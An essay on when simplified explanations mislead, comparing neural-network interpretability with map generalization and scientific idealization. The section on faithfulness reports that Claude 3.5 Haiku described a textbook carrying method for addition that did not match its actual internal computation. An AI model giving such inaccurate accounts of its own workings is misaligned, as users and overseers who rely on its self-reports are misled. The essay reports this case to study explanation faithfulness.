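# When a simplified explanation of a neural network becomes misleading

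## What is simplified when a neural network is explained?

An explanation of a neural network describes how the network gets from an input to an output. It can be a sentence, a picture, a list of rules or a smaller program. Neural networks translate text, read medical scans and write software, and their developers, regulators and users have reasons to ask how they arrive at their results. The research field that tries to answer is called interpretability. Its explanations are simplified because a network carries out far more arithmetic than a person can follow. A simplification can teach readers something true about the network or leave them with a false belief about it, and they often can't tell which from the explanation alone.

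### What a network computes

A neural network works on lists of numbers. A photograph is represented by the brightness of its pixels, and a text by numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to each sum. For example, a unit that receives the numbers 3 and 1 and has weights 2 and −1 computes the sum 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A common rule, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so this unit passes on 5. The formula for a whole layer is σ(Wh + b), where h is the incoming list, W is the table of weights, b is a list of constants and σ is the rule.

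A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Training normally sets the weights through an automatic procedure that adjusts them slightly, over and over, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that a programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that can learn to recognise objects. The trained network, however, contains millions of weights that no programmer chose.

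A mechanism is the series of steps by which a network turns an input into an output, described as causes and effects among its internal parts. The parts can be single units, whole layers or patterns spread over many units. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any organisation of activations, and of the operations on them, that produces a particular behaviour. The same network's mechanism can therefore be described coarsely or in fine detail.

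Anyone who has a neural network's weights can give the most detailed description of its computation by writing down every multiplication and sum for a given input. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, count such a listing as a perfectly complete explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and count the full trace of the computation as a formal proof that f(x) = y, where f is the network, x is the input and y is the output.

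The complete description of a network is also close to useless for a person. According to Gilpin and colleagues, ResNet, a well-known image classifier, has about 50 million learned numbers and performs some ten billion operations to classify one image. Someone who checked one operation per second without a break would need more than 300 years for that image, and would still not know what the network would do with the next one. Lillicrap and Kording have the complete description of such networks but know nobody who feels they grasp how the processing works. They conclude that understanding, at least so far, requires a compact description.

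### Surrogates, and what they do to the original

A surrogate is a simpler model or description used in place of a network to explain it. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) gives one formal version. Let f be the network, T a candidate explanation and A a region of possible inputs. L(T, f, A) measures how badly T approximates f on A, and Ω(T) measures how complex T is, for instance by its number of rules or the depth of a decision tree. T explains f on A if both are low. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds a chosen set of questions about the network that the surrogate has to answer. An explanation there also has a permitted form and a measure of how wrong its answers are.

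One small example comes from the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of a network that plays a miniature version of it. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave such a network to two language models, together with the game's rules and code, and asked each to translate the weights into an ordinary program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions that the researchers tested. According to both translations, two units in the first layer encode the ball's direction of travel, and four others compute the column where it will come down, accounting for rebounds off the walls. They also agree that the next layer steers the paddle to that column and that the bricks have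 no influence.

This is an unusually easy case because Astra set only about 4 percent of the 20,486 weights and left the rest at zero, whereas ordinary training gives nearly every weight some value. How far a network can be simplified also depends on its task. Lillicrap and Kording observe that three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, although 255,168 different games are possible, but nobody knows a comparably short recipe for Go. They also note that heavily compressed systems tend to perform poorly on complex tasks. For such tasks, a surrogate short enough to read will usually differ from the network somewhere.

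The most familiar simplification is leaving parts out. A description of the Breakout network that lists only the units that track the ball omits most of the network, but the listed units exist and behave as described. A saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of an input said to have mattered most to the output, also omits everything that happens between input and output.

An explanation can also alter the parts it keeps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also wrote a Breakout network, with much smaller weights, so its units do not always switch fully on or off. A translation into if-then rules treats each unit as either fully on or fully off. Goworek and colleagues found that such rules can match this network exactly on every board that can arise in a game, but that the exact match does not extend to boards that cannot arise.

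The most drastic change is to replace the network with a different process. LIME, a method that Gilpin and colleagues describe, makes many small changes to one input, records the network's output for each and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Near that input, the sum may predict the network's output very well, but its additions are not steps that the network performs. The formal definition above allows this replacement because it compares what T and f do, not how they do it.

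### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the network computes, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for repeatedly confusing the two, and their distinction has since become standard.

An explanation of a neural network can be plausible without being faithful to what the network computes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. They found parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the result and another that works out the last digit. When someone asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one, which is a plausible but unfaithful explanation. On their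 evidence, the account with the parallel paths is faithful, although people might find it less believable.

Plausibility depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may persuade a layperson while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning. Faithfulness does not vary with the audience in this way, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that nobody should measure it by asking people whether an explanation looks right. Raters who already understood the network would not need the explanation.

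Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the network, so it loses information by definition and will differ from the network on some inputs. Whether this makes every explanation of an opaque network wrong is disputed. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want a graded measure that would let researchers call a method faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. As with LIME, faithfulness also depends on what the explanation is supposed to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. An explanation can match the outputs well even if its intermediate steps differ from the network's.

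### Three terms from the laboratory

An intervention deliberately changes an internal activation to see whether the output changes. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found activations that represented Texas as a step towards the answer, Austin. When they replaced Texas with California at that step, the model answered Sacramento. If the Texas activations had accompanied the answer without contributing to it, the model would still have answered Austin. Interventions thus give evidence about causes that observation alone cannot, though Barez and colleagues warn that changing a behaviour by intervention is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it.

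An input is out of distribution when it is unlike those used to fit or test the network or its explanation. Goworek and colleagues had Astra write networks that recognise handwritten digits, and these classified about half of the test images correctly. A network written for upright digits got only 12 percent right when the digits were rotated by a quarter turn, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. Explanations also have a limited range. The rules extracted from Opus 5.5's Breakout network stop matching it exactly on boards that could never arise in play, which are out of distribution. A perfect score on familiar inputs does not show where that range ends.

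A sparse autoencoder is a trained tool that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers use one because single units often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the activations for one patch of an image are a list x of 768 numbers. An encoder turns x into a longer list, z = ReLU(Wx + b), with 8,192 entries, one per feature, and a decoder rebuilds the original 768 numbers from z. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt list. It also penalises large values in z, which pushes the tool towards using only a few features at a time. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. On test images, the rebuilt activations captured 99.78 percent of the variation in the originals. This figure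 doesn't show whether the network uses the missing 0.22 percent. Barez and colleagues therefore list a separate check, which is to put the rebuilt activations into the network and see whether it still behaves as before.

### Incomplete, inaccurate, misleading, deceptive

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) reports an experiment in which Kulesza and colleagues separately varied the completeness and soundness of explanations of a recommendation system. By their definitions, a complete explanation tells the whole truth, and a sound one tells nothing but the truth. They found that completeness mattered for whether participants understood the system accurately, so leaving things out of an explanation can do damage even when everything it states is true.

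An explanation is misleading if it leads its intended reader to a false belief relevant to the question they are asking, even if nobody meant it to. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of the prediction. The judge believes the explanation describes the model's real reasons and may rely on it in a legal decision. An inaccurate explanation does not always mislead. For example, an engineer who knows that a weighted sum approximates the network only near one input can use it there without believing anything false about the network.

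Strictly speaking, a deceptive explanation is a misleading one that someone made or chose in order to mislead. Some authors use the word more loosely. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022), for example, warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may deceive a user", without mentioning intent. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to offer a simplified description to win trust when users cannot understand its limits, and worse to tune the description to hide undesirable features of the system.

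The amount of detail an explanation leaves out does not determine whether it is misleading. A physicist who describes a gas by its temperature and pressure discards the state of every atom and still predicts the gas's behaviour accurately. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the comparison carries over to brains, because gas atoms are interchangeable and brain cells may each be unique. The same worry applies to the units of a trained network, but it concerns which details are safe to drop, not how many.

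For example, suppose the Breakout network is explained in one sentence: it works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. This explanation leaves out all 20,486 weights, but it is enough for a reader who wants to know how the network keeps the ball in play. A reader who wants to know whether the network could cope with a board whose left and right are swapped will probably conclude that it could, since balls land on mirrored boards too. When Goworek and colleagues tested this, the network scored 0.5, compared with around 500 on the standard game. A full list of the weights would hardly have helped the second reader, but adding that the weights suit only one orientation of the board would have prevented the mistake.

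So an explanation's quality depends partly on what the reader wants it for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly observe that someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a less precise explanation than someone who must guarantee its safety. Judging any explanation of a neural network therefore means asking which of its simplifications leave the reader with a false belief that matters for what they want to know.

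## When does a simplified map mislead its reader?

Mapmakers select, smooth, merge, move and exaggerate features to keep a map readable at a small scale, a process they call generalization. The geographer Mark Monmonier, in *How to Lie with Maps*, calls these changes "little white lies" and argues that a map without them would be useless. Researchers have also measured how some of these changes affect map users' decisions.

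### Why a small map can't just be a shrunken one

A map's scale is the ratio of a length on the map to the length it represents on the ground. At 1:10,000, one centimetre represents 100 metres. A larger second number means a smaller scale, and the room for detail about a given area of ground shrinks with the square of that number. One square inch of paper covers about 16 acres at 1:10,000 and nearly 16 million acres at 1:10,000,000, according to Monmonier.

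Mapmakers can't shrink every symbol in proportion to the map's scale, because some would become too small to see. Monmonier gives the example of a road symbol 1/50 inch wide. At 1:24,000 the symbol covers 40 feet of ground, which may be the road's true width. At 1:100,000 it covers 167 feet, an area that should also show pavements, houses and side streets. The mapmaker has to drop these, move them or print them on top of one another.

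### Six kinds of change

Selection determines which features go on the map. American topographic maps at 1:24,000 leave out woods smaller than one acre unless they serve as landmarks or windbreaks. Selection misleads when readers assume a rule that the mapmaker did not follow. Most people expect a map of a country to include large towns before small ones. The Leventhal Map & Education Center's *Cartographic Techniques* describes a 1978 tourist map, published by South Africa's apartheid government, that omits black settlements but includes white cities with fewer residents. The cities on the map exist, but a tourist who trusts the usual rule will believe that few people live in the blank areas.

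Simplifying a map removes some of the points that define a line such as a coast or a border. Hodza (2020), in *Point, Line, and Area Generalization*, mentions a simplified outline of the US states that needs 95 percent less storage than the original, with changes that viewers barely notice. But someone who measured the length of the border on it would get too low a figure, because every dropped bend shortens the line.

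In aggregation, one symbol replaces several features, as when a single dot stands for twenty tornadoes. Soil maps rely on it heavily. Soil scientists take samples with a drill and can't find every small patch, so an area labelled as soil A may contain some soil B. This matters little to a regional planner, but a farmer who digs in one spot may find soil B where the map shows soil A. The textbook chapter *Generalization in cartography* makes an exception for small lakes and islands, which mapmakers do not merge, since a merged lake would show water where there is land.

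Displacement moves features apart so that their symbols don't overlap. If a railway runs right beside a road, their lines may overlap on a small-scale map. Esri, a company that makes mapping software, recommends choosing which one to move based on the map's purpose. On a road map, the road stays in place and the railway shifts. Readers can still see that the railway follows the road, and on which side, but they can't measure the true distance between them from the map.

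Mapmakers exaggerate features that would otherwise be too small to see, a deliberate falsehood of a kind that scientific models also contain. *Generalization in cartography* gives the example of a highway 27 metres wide drawn as a one-millimetre line on a 1:300,000 map, which corresponds to 300 metres on the ground. Few drivers would take the line's width as a measurement of the road. The opposite change may cause more trouble. Hodza warns that when a mapmaker reduces a narrow river from an area to a single line, some users think boats can't use it.

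Classification sorts features or numbers into groups, each with its own symbol. Monmonier uses different class limits to map the same data, the percentage of homes without a telephone in the northeastern United States in 1960. With limits at 10 and 15 percent, most states fall into the worst group. With limits at 20 and 30 percent, only one state does, and eight fall into the best group. Both maps are correct according to their keys, but the first makes the region look as if it has poor communications and the second makes them look good. A map is deceptive in the strict sense if the mapmaker picks the limits to create a false impression.

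Classification can also mislead unintentionally. At a junction near Rochester, New York, builders had started but not finished the lanes that would take drivers from Route 104 westbound onto Route 590 northbound. Commercial road maps marked the junction with the same small diamonds as complete interchanges. Drivers who trusted the symbol had to continue to the next exit and double back. Most other readers were unaffected because they did not need that turn.

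### A town on the wrong side of the river

The diamonds near Rochester are in roughly the right place, but they imply a connection that does not exist. Likewise, a simplified line can be close to the original everywhere and still mislead readers about how features on the map relate.

*The Douglas-peucker algorithm* (Wu, da Silva and Márquez, 2004) describes a classic method for simplifying lines, reputed to produce the results that look most like the original. The algorithm joins the two ends of the line with a straight segment and finds the original point farthest from it. If that point is farther away than a chosen tolerance, the algorithm keeps it, splits the line there and repeats the procedure on both parts. Otherwise it drops all the points between the two ends.

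A river runs through the points (0,0), (2,1), (4,3), (6,1) and (8,0), and the tolerance is 2. The first segment joins (0,0) to (8,0), and the three points between its ends lie 1, 3 and 1 units away from it. Since 3 is more than the tolerance, the algorithm keeps (4,3) and splits the segment there. The left half lies on the line 3x − 4y = 0, so (2,1) is |3·2 − 4·1| / 5 = 0.4 units from it. By symmetry, (6,1) is also 0.4 units from the right half. Both distances are within the tolerance, so the algorithm drops the two points, and the simplified river runs through (0,0), (4,3) and (8,0).

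A town at (2,1.2) would lie just north of the real river, which passes through (2,1). The simplified river passes through (2,1.5), so the map would show the town on the south bank. None of the river's five original points is more than 0.4 from the simplified line, and their average distance from it is only 0.16. The map is still good enough for a reader who wants to know the river's general course, but someone travelling to the town from the south would wrongly believe there is no river to cross.

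A stricter tolerance is a poor fix. In this example, any tolerance below 0.4 restores both dropped points, which makes the river as detailed as before. More generally, whenever the algorithm straightens a bend, a town may lie between the old line and the new one. Even a very small average error therefore does not guarantee that the town stays on the correct side of the river.

Cartographers use topological checks to test such relations directly. Topological relations, such as containment and connection, do not depend on exact distances. Corcoran, Mooney and Winstanley (2011), in *Planar and non-planar topologically consistent vector map simplification*, prove that a simplified line keeps every town on its original side if and only if no town lies in an area enclosed between the old line and the new one. To test a town, a program follows a ray from it in any fixed direction and counts how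 often the ray crosses either line. An odd total means the town lies between the lines. For example, a town at (2,1.2) is north of the real river, so a ray going north from it crosses only the simplified river. The total is 1, and the program flags the town. A town at (3,1) is south of both lines, so its ray crosses both, and the even total means there is no conflict.

Wu and colleagues describe Saalfeld's proposal for repairing such conflicts, which is to keep splitting the offending segment until they disappear. This adds detail only where it is needed to keep a relation correct. In the example, one more split restores (2,1) and puts the town back on the north bank. The point (6,1) can stay out because omitting it doesn't put any town on the wrong bank.

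This check protects only the features listed in the database, so an unlisted town can still end up on the wrong side of the simplified line. Roads and other lines are harder to test than towns. Checking only a road's endpoints is quicker, but Corcoran and colleagues prove that this is reliable only if the line being simplified never doubles back.

### What the Tube map keeps

The London Tube map keeps the order of stations along each line and shows where lines connect, but it gives up most information about distance and direction. Harry Beck sketched it in 1931, and the Underground adopted it in 1933. He used only vertical, horizontal and 45-degree lines, enlarged the crowded centre and left out everything on the surface except the Thames. Zhan Guo, a transport researcher, gives an example of the distortion in *Mind the Map!*: the tracks between Paddington and Notting Hill Gate run north–south,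 but the map shows them running east–west.

Most passengers lose little when a subway map is geometrically inaccurate. Monmonier writes that they usually want to know where they are on the system, where to change trains, which direction to take and how many stops to count. They can work all of this out from the order of stations and the connections between lines, and he thinks a geometrically accurate map would not work as well.

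Passengers sometimes also want to know which of two routes is quicker, or whether they need a train at all. They can't reliably judge this from the map, although the visible lengths of its lines make it seem that they can. For example, the map exaggerates the distance between Queensway and Bayswater stations, whose entrances are about 100 metres apart. *Map-Induced Journey-Planning Biases for a Simple Network* (Roberts and Rose, 2017) reports that passengers make about four Underground journeys a day between the two, changing trains on the way.

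### How strongly the map affects passengers' routes

Guo (2011) tried to measure this influence with a survey of more than 250,000 Underground trips from 1998 to 2005. The analysis covers 18,894 of them, all between stations with at least two plausible routes. Guo measured each route's length on the map by hand in Photoshop and took the travel times from the transport authority's model of the network.

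The study uses a multinomial logit model, a standard tool for predicting choices. Each possible route i gets a score V(i), a weighted sum of properties such as minutes on the train, minutes of waiting and number of changes. The model predicts that a passenger takes route i with probability exp(V(i)) / Σ exp(V(j)), where the sum runs over all routes j available for that trip. The study estimates the weights that best fit the recorded choices.

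Guo first fitted the model without map information. Time on the train then had a weight of −0.554, so routes with more train time were less popular. When Guo added each route's length on the map and its number of stations, that weight shrank to −0.169. Much of the apparent effect of travel time may therefore have come from the map.

Guo compares the influence of map distance and travel time by their elasticities, which give the percentage change in the chance that a passenger chooses a route when one of the route's properties grows by one percent. In a draft of the paper, the elasticity is −0.0416 for map distance and −0.0194 for travel time. A ten percent increase in map distance therefore cuts the chance by about 0.4 percent, and the same increase in travel time cuts it by about 0.2 percent. The ratio of the elasticities is 2.14, consistent with the factor of two reported in the published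 abstract. Among people who travelled at least five days a week, the ratio was still 1.69. The draft prints two different map elasticities for this group, but even the smaller one gives a ratio of about 1.5.

The data support a weaker claim than Guo's conclusion that passengers often trust the map more than their own experience. Both elasticities are small, so the map is the stronger of two weak influences on the average trip. The survey recorded only the routes passengers took, so Guo had to reconstruct the alternatives by rule. Since everybody used much the same map, Guo also could not observe how the same passengers would have chosen with a different one. Guo warns against generalizing from London, where the map is unusually popular and the Underground prohibits alternative views of the network.

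Other researchers have since varied the map while leaving the network unchanged. In one such experiment, *Redesigning subway map to mitigate bottleneck congestion* (2017), by Guo and four co-authors, people who did not know Washington DC planned subway trips there. According to *Do you believe in transit schematic maps?*, by Grison, Leprévost and Morgagni, when the map showed a direct route as 20 percent longer relative to the alternative, up to 6 percent more participants chose the alternative, which required a change of trains. With a 40 percent increase, the figure rose to 10 percent.

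Grison and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,482 people who did not know the Paris network. With the standard map, they chose the eastern of two routes 81.8 percent of the time. The share rose to 87.5 percent when the map made the western route 40 percent longer relative to the eastern one. An earlier experiment with regular Paris travellers had found no comparable effect. About a third of the non-residents' answers contained errors, mostly about where to change trains, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Still, the experiments show that the way a map is drawn can change people's choices. They also suggest that people who know a network are less influenced by the map than Guo's figures for regular London passengers imply.

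Roberts and Rose accept that the Tube map influences passengers, but they doubt that making it more accurate is the answer. The best-known case is the trip from Paddington to Bond Street. The map makes two routes look about equally long, although one takes up to 15 percent more time, and about 30 percent of passengers choose the slower one. Roberts, Gray and Lesnik (2016), in *Preference versus performance*, describe this as a finding about one region of the map. Roberts and Rose think it may be acceptable for a minority of passengers to take slower routes in exchange for a map that everyone can read. Accurate geography would bring back the bends that Beck removed and make all routes harder to follow.

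Their own experiments show that people can choose badly even when a map correctly shows which route is longer. They asked 162 students, and then another 81, to plan trips on the Docklands Light Railway, a small network in east London, using one of several map designs. For eleven of the trips, the best route was to change at Poplar. A detour through Stratford was about 50 percent longer, passed eight more stations and looked longer on every design. Students still chose Stratford in 17 to 23 percent of these trials when the map had a straight east–west axis, compared with 3 to 6 percent on a design without the axis.

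Roberts and Rose attribute the difference to the direction of the line from Poplar to Stratford. On the maps with the axis, it runs partly eastwards, towards the destinations, while on the better design it runs north-west, away from them. People apparently stay on a train as long as it seems to be going roughly the right way. The trips were imaginary and the students rarely used the railway, so real passengers may make the mistake less often.

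The students were also poor judges of the maps. The design then in use on the trains caused the most outright planning errors, but students who had just used it ranked it well ahead of the others. In the terms used for neural networks, the map's plausibility was a poor guide to its quality.

### How far the comparison with networks goes

Like a map, an explanation of a neural network has to leave out most of its subject, and its value depends on which relations it keeps. The river example applies almost directly. Suppose a bank's network gives applicants slightly lower credit scores as their income rises from 40,000 to 45,000, against the general trend. A surrogate model that smooths out this dip may have a tiny average error, but it gets the direction of the effect wrong for applicants in that range, and the direction may be the one thing they want to know.

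The Tube map's counterpart is a diagram showing which parts of a network feed into which. It can show every connection correctly without showing how strong any of them is. Readers who take the length or thickness of an arrow as a sign of strength will be misled unless the designer meant it that way. The Docklands experiments suggest that layout alone can mislead readers in a similar way.

Maps have some safeguards that explanations of neural networks mostly lack. Most maps state their scale, so readers know how much detail to expect. They don't expect a map at 1:10,000,000 to show individual houses, for example. An explanation of a network has no equivalent number. A score for how closely a surrogate matches the network may look like one, but readers can't tell from it what kind of detail is missing.

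Map readers also know many of the conventions. Hodza notes that mapmakers seldom tell users which changes they have made, but many people still understand that a road drawn one millimetre wide on a 1:50,000 map is not really 50 metres wide, because they have seen many maps and real roads. Few people have comparable experience with the inside of a neural network, and whether a written caveat can make up for that is a separate question. Knowing the conventions does not protect map readers completely. Roberts and Rose point out that a newcomer to a city can't tell which parts of its transit map are accurate and which the designer distorted to fit a long station name.

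Surveyors can also safeguard against errors by checking the territory independently of the map. Under the American standards that Monmonier describes, inspectors of maps at 1:20,000 or smaller compare well-defined points, such as road junctions, with their true positions, and at least 90 percent must be within 1/50 inch of their correct place on the map. The other 10 percent can be wrong by any amount, and the guidelines encourage inspectors to ignore features that the mapmaker may have moved on purpose. Still, the inspector and the mapmaker can agree on what a road junction is and where to find it.

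Researchers can read every weight and activation in a neural network exactly, but the things that an explanation names are harder to check. According to the translations of the Breakout network, for example, a group of units computes where the ball will come down. Researchers can't confirm this from any single number in the network. The match between the translations' moves and the network's is evidence about the network's outputs. To check the step in between, researchers have to decide what would count as computing a landing place, change the units' activations and interpret what happens.

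## How can a scientific model that is false still explain?

Physicists explain the pressure in a balloon with a model in which gas molecules have no size and exert no forces on one another. They know that no real gas is like this. Philosophers of science disagree about why a false model helps people understand a real gas, and about when it stops helping.

### Leaving out and misstating

Abstraction means leaving something out, as when a description of a falling ball never mentions its colour. Idealization means stating something false on purpose, as when a calculation sets air resistance to zero even though air slows the ball down. The philosopher Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, also calls an assumption an idealization if scientists make it without caring whether it is true.

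The standard account of gases contains both abstraction and false assumptions. The ideal gas law is PV = nRT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas in moles, T the temperature and R a constant. Doyle, Egan and colleagues point out in *Non-Factive Understanding* that the law doesn't mention molecules, so it abstracts from them. The false assumptions about molecules are in the model from which physicists derive the law.

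The derivation starts with all the states the gas could be in, each weighted by its relative probability. The sum of these weights is Z = Σ exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy of a state and k is Boltzmann's constant. If none of the N molecules affects any other, the number of states open to each one grows in proportion to the volume, so Z is proportional to V^N. The only term in ln Z that depends on volume is then N ln V, so ln Z changes with volume at the rate N/V. The pressure is kT times this rate, so PV = NkT, which is the ideal gas law because Nk equals nR.

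If the molecules did affect one another, physicists would have to replace V^N with a sum over the positions of all the molecules at once. Assuming that they don't interact keeps the derivation short. But according to Doyle and colleagues, this assumption conflicts with the rest of the derivation, because a gas needs some interaction between its molecules to settle into a state with a definite temperature and pressure.

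Abstraction and idealization are harder to tell apart in an equation than in a description. An equation with no term for air resistance gives the same answers as one in which the resistance is zero. So leaving a factor that affects the result out of a calculation amounts to making a false statement. Potochnik's *Abandoning Veritism* gives the example of biologists who use game theory to explain how cooperation evolved. They have to assume something about how organisms inherit their behaviour, so they falsely assume that each strategy spreads in proportion to its success.

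### The same gas in two containers

The van der Waals equation corrects both falsehoods about the molecules. For one mole of gas, it is P = RT/(V − b) − a/V². The constant b accounts for the space the molecules take up, and a measures how strongly they attract each other. For carbon dioxide, a is 3.59 L² atm/mol² and b is 0.0427 L/mol. The table gives the pressure of one mole at 320 K (47 °C) in a large and a small container.

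| Equation | Pressure in 24.6 L | Pressure in 0.5 L |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas law | 1.067 atm | 52.5 atm |
| Corrected for molecular size only | 1.069 atm | 57.4 atm |
| Corrected for attraction only | 1.061 atm | 38.2 atm |
| Van der Waals (both corrections) | 1.063 atm | 43.1 atm |

The ideal gas law differs from the van der Waals equation by about 0.4 percent in the large container and is about 22 percent too high in the small one. Its assumptions are equally false in both, but the gas is 49 times denser in the small container, so the molecules' size and attraction matter much more. The van der Waals equation is also an approximation, so the errors relative to real carbon dioxide will be slightly different.

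The errors shrink as the volume V grows because the ideal gas law leaves out terms that are divided by powers of V. *Idealizations and Understanding* (Sullivan and Khalifa, 2019) discusses the more general virial equation, PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …, in which B accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, C for interactions between triplets, and so on. The ideal gas law keeps only the 1. For a mole of van der Waals gas, B equals b − a/RT, which is about −0.094 litres here, so the correction B/V is about −0.004 in the large container and −0.19 in the small one.

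Whether the error misleads someone depends on what they want to know. Suppose a technician reads 43.1 atm on the gauge of the half-litre container and uses the ideal gas law to calculate how much carbon dioxide is inside. The law gives 0.82 moles, but the container holds one mole. A colleague who only wants to know whether heating the container will raise the pressure gets the right answer from either equation.

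### Three reasons to idealize

*Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) distinguishes three practices of idealization. In Galilean idealization, scientists simplify a problem so they can solve it and expect to remove the false assumption later. A physicist might first calculate a cannonball's path without air resistance, then add it once better methods are available. In minimalist idealization, scientists keep only the factors that give rise to the phenomenon and don't plan to add the others back. In multiple-models idealization, they use several models with incompatible assumptions, each suited to a different purpose, and don't expect a single model to replace them all.

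The ideal gas law can fall under any of these headings. It is Galilean for someone who treats it as a step towards the van der Waals equation, and minimalist for someone who uses it to show which factors matter in a thin gas. Scientists who switch between the two equations, assuming forces between molecules in one calculation and none in the next, are using multiple models.

The Galilean defence of a falsehood relies on being able to remove it, which can be difficult. *Deidealization*, a study of how modellers try to do this, concludes that removing an idealization seldom means simply reversing the step that introduced it. Replacing one false assumption with a true one can make a model less accurate. In the table's half-litre container, correcting only the size of the molecules raises the error from 22 to 33 percent, because the two falsehoods in the ideal gas law partly cancel each other.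 *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) also finds the usual picture of reversal too neat, but argues that physicists can justify an idealization without reversing it completely.

### Distorting only what makes no difference

The philosopher Michael Strevens defends minimalist idealization without relying on later repairs. His defence uses the idea of a difference-maker, a factor whose change or removal would change the outcome being explained. In his view, a good idealization distorts only factors that make no difference, and the distortion is a sign to the reader that they are irrelevant. *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization* applies this view to Boyle's law, according to which a gas's pressure is inversely proportional to its volume at constant temperature. The ideal gas model gives molecules zero size, so they never collide with one another. On Strevens's account, this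 indicates that collisions play no part in explaining the law.

Strevens's biological example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Two copies of the gene cause a severe illness, but one copy gives considerable protection against malaria. To explain why the gene persists in places with malaria, biologists can use a model that leaves out genetic drift, the random changes in how common a gene is. Drift exists in every real population, but Strevens holds that it contributes nothing to this explanation.

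The most serious difficulty for this account is that what makes a difference depends on the question. The essay *Idealisations in Economics* explains that a factor may affect a quantity's exact value without affecting its rough value. Forces between molecules are irrelevant to why the carbon dioxide in the large container has a pressure of roughly one atmosphere, so a model that ignores them can still explain this. But the same model can't explain why the pressure is 1.063 atm and not 1.067, because the forces are essential to that explanation.

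Strevens can accept this because he judges relevance by the particular phenomenon a scientist wants to explain. But it means nobody can call an idealization harmless until someone has stated the question and how precise the answer must be. It also makes an idealization a weaker signal of what is irrelevant, because a student who meets the ideal gas model without knowing what it is for can't tell which question the missing collisions are irrelevant to.

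Potochnik objects that scientists also distort factors that do make a difference. Biologists who study natural selection often assume an infinitely large population to ignore drift. Suppose each of n offspring independently has a 60 percent chance of carrying a trait. The share with the trait will typically miss 60 percent by about 15 percentage points if n is 10, and by about 1.5 points if n is 1,000. This chance variation shrinks towards zero as n grows. Potochnik thinks biologists may use the assumption to study selection even when drift influenced the outcome, as long as drift didn't swamp the effect of selection. In a study of drift, the same assumption would remove what the biologists wanted to explain.

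Taken literally, the assumption of an infinite population doesn't make sense in these models. If infinitely many animals have a trait and infinitely many lack it, the percentage that has it is undefined. Strevens therefore interprets the assumption as a statement about the trend as finite populations get larger.

Another objection, from *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, is that many of the best scientific models can't be split into an accurate part that explains and an inaccurate part that distorts only irrelevant factors. The van der Waals equation makes this split look easy because it has one constant for the size of molecules and another for the attraction between them. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* proposes a different justification for models that distort their subject throughout. Physically very different systems sometimes show the same large-scale behaviour,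 and a model that shares this behaviour may help explain it even if it misrepresents the factors that make a difference to it. Readers would have little reason to trust the individual parts of such a model.

### Can a falsehood add to understanding?

For Strevens, idealizations help by showing what is irrelevant. The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives them a larger role in *True Enough* (2017), where she calls them "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that they are central to scientific understanding. In her account, they exemplify features that they share with real things. Similarly, a paint card has the colour of the paint and draws attention to it, although it is otherwise nothing like a wall. The ideal gas displays some important features of real gases and leaves out distracting ones.

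In Elgin's account, a false assumption has to be true enough, meaning that people can safely ignore how far it is from the truth. Potochnik describes this as depending on the assumption's role. To derive the ideal gas law, scientists may assume that molecules don't interact, but asserting this as a central claim about what gases are would be a serious error.

Potochnik adds that whether a false model explains also depends on what the scientists are trying to understand. On her view, people understand a phenomenon when they grasp a causal pattern in it that is relevant to their interests. A causal pattern is a regularity in how changing one thing would change another, usually within limits and with exceptions. She imagines a can of hairspray in a car on a hot day. The rising pressure in the can fits the ideal gas law, while the heat in the car fits the pattern of the greenhouse effect, in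 which sunlight enters through the windows more easily than heat radiation leaves. Someone who wants to understand one of these patterns can simplify the other away.

Potochnik criticizes Elgin for expecting the accepted parts of science to form a coherent whole. Idealized models often contradict one another, as the two gas equations do on whether molecules attract each other. She sees no need to reconcile such models if they serve different purposes.

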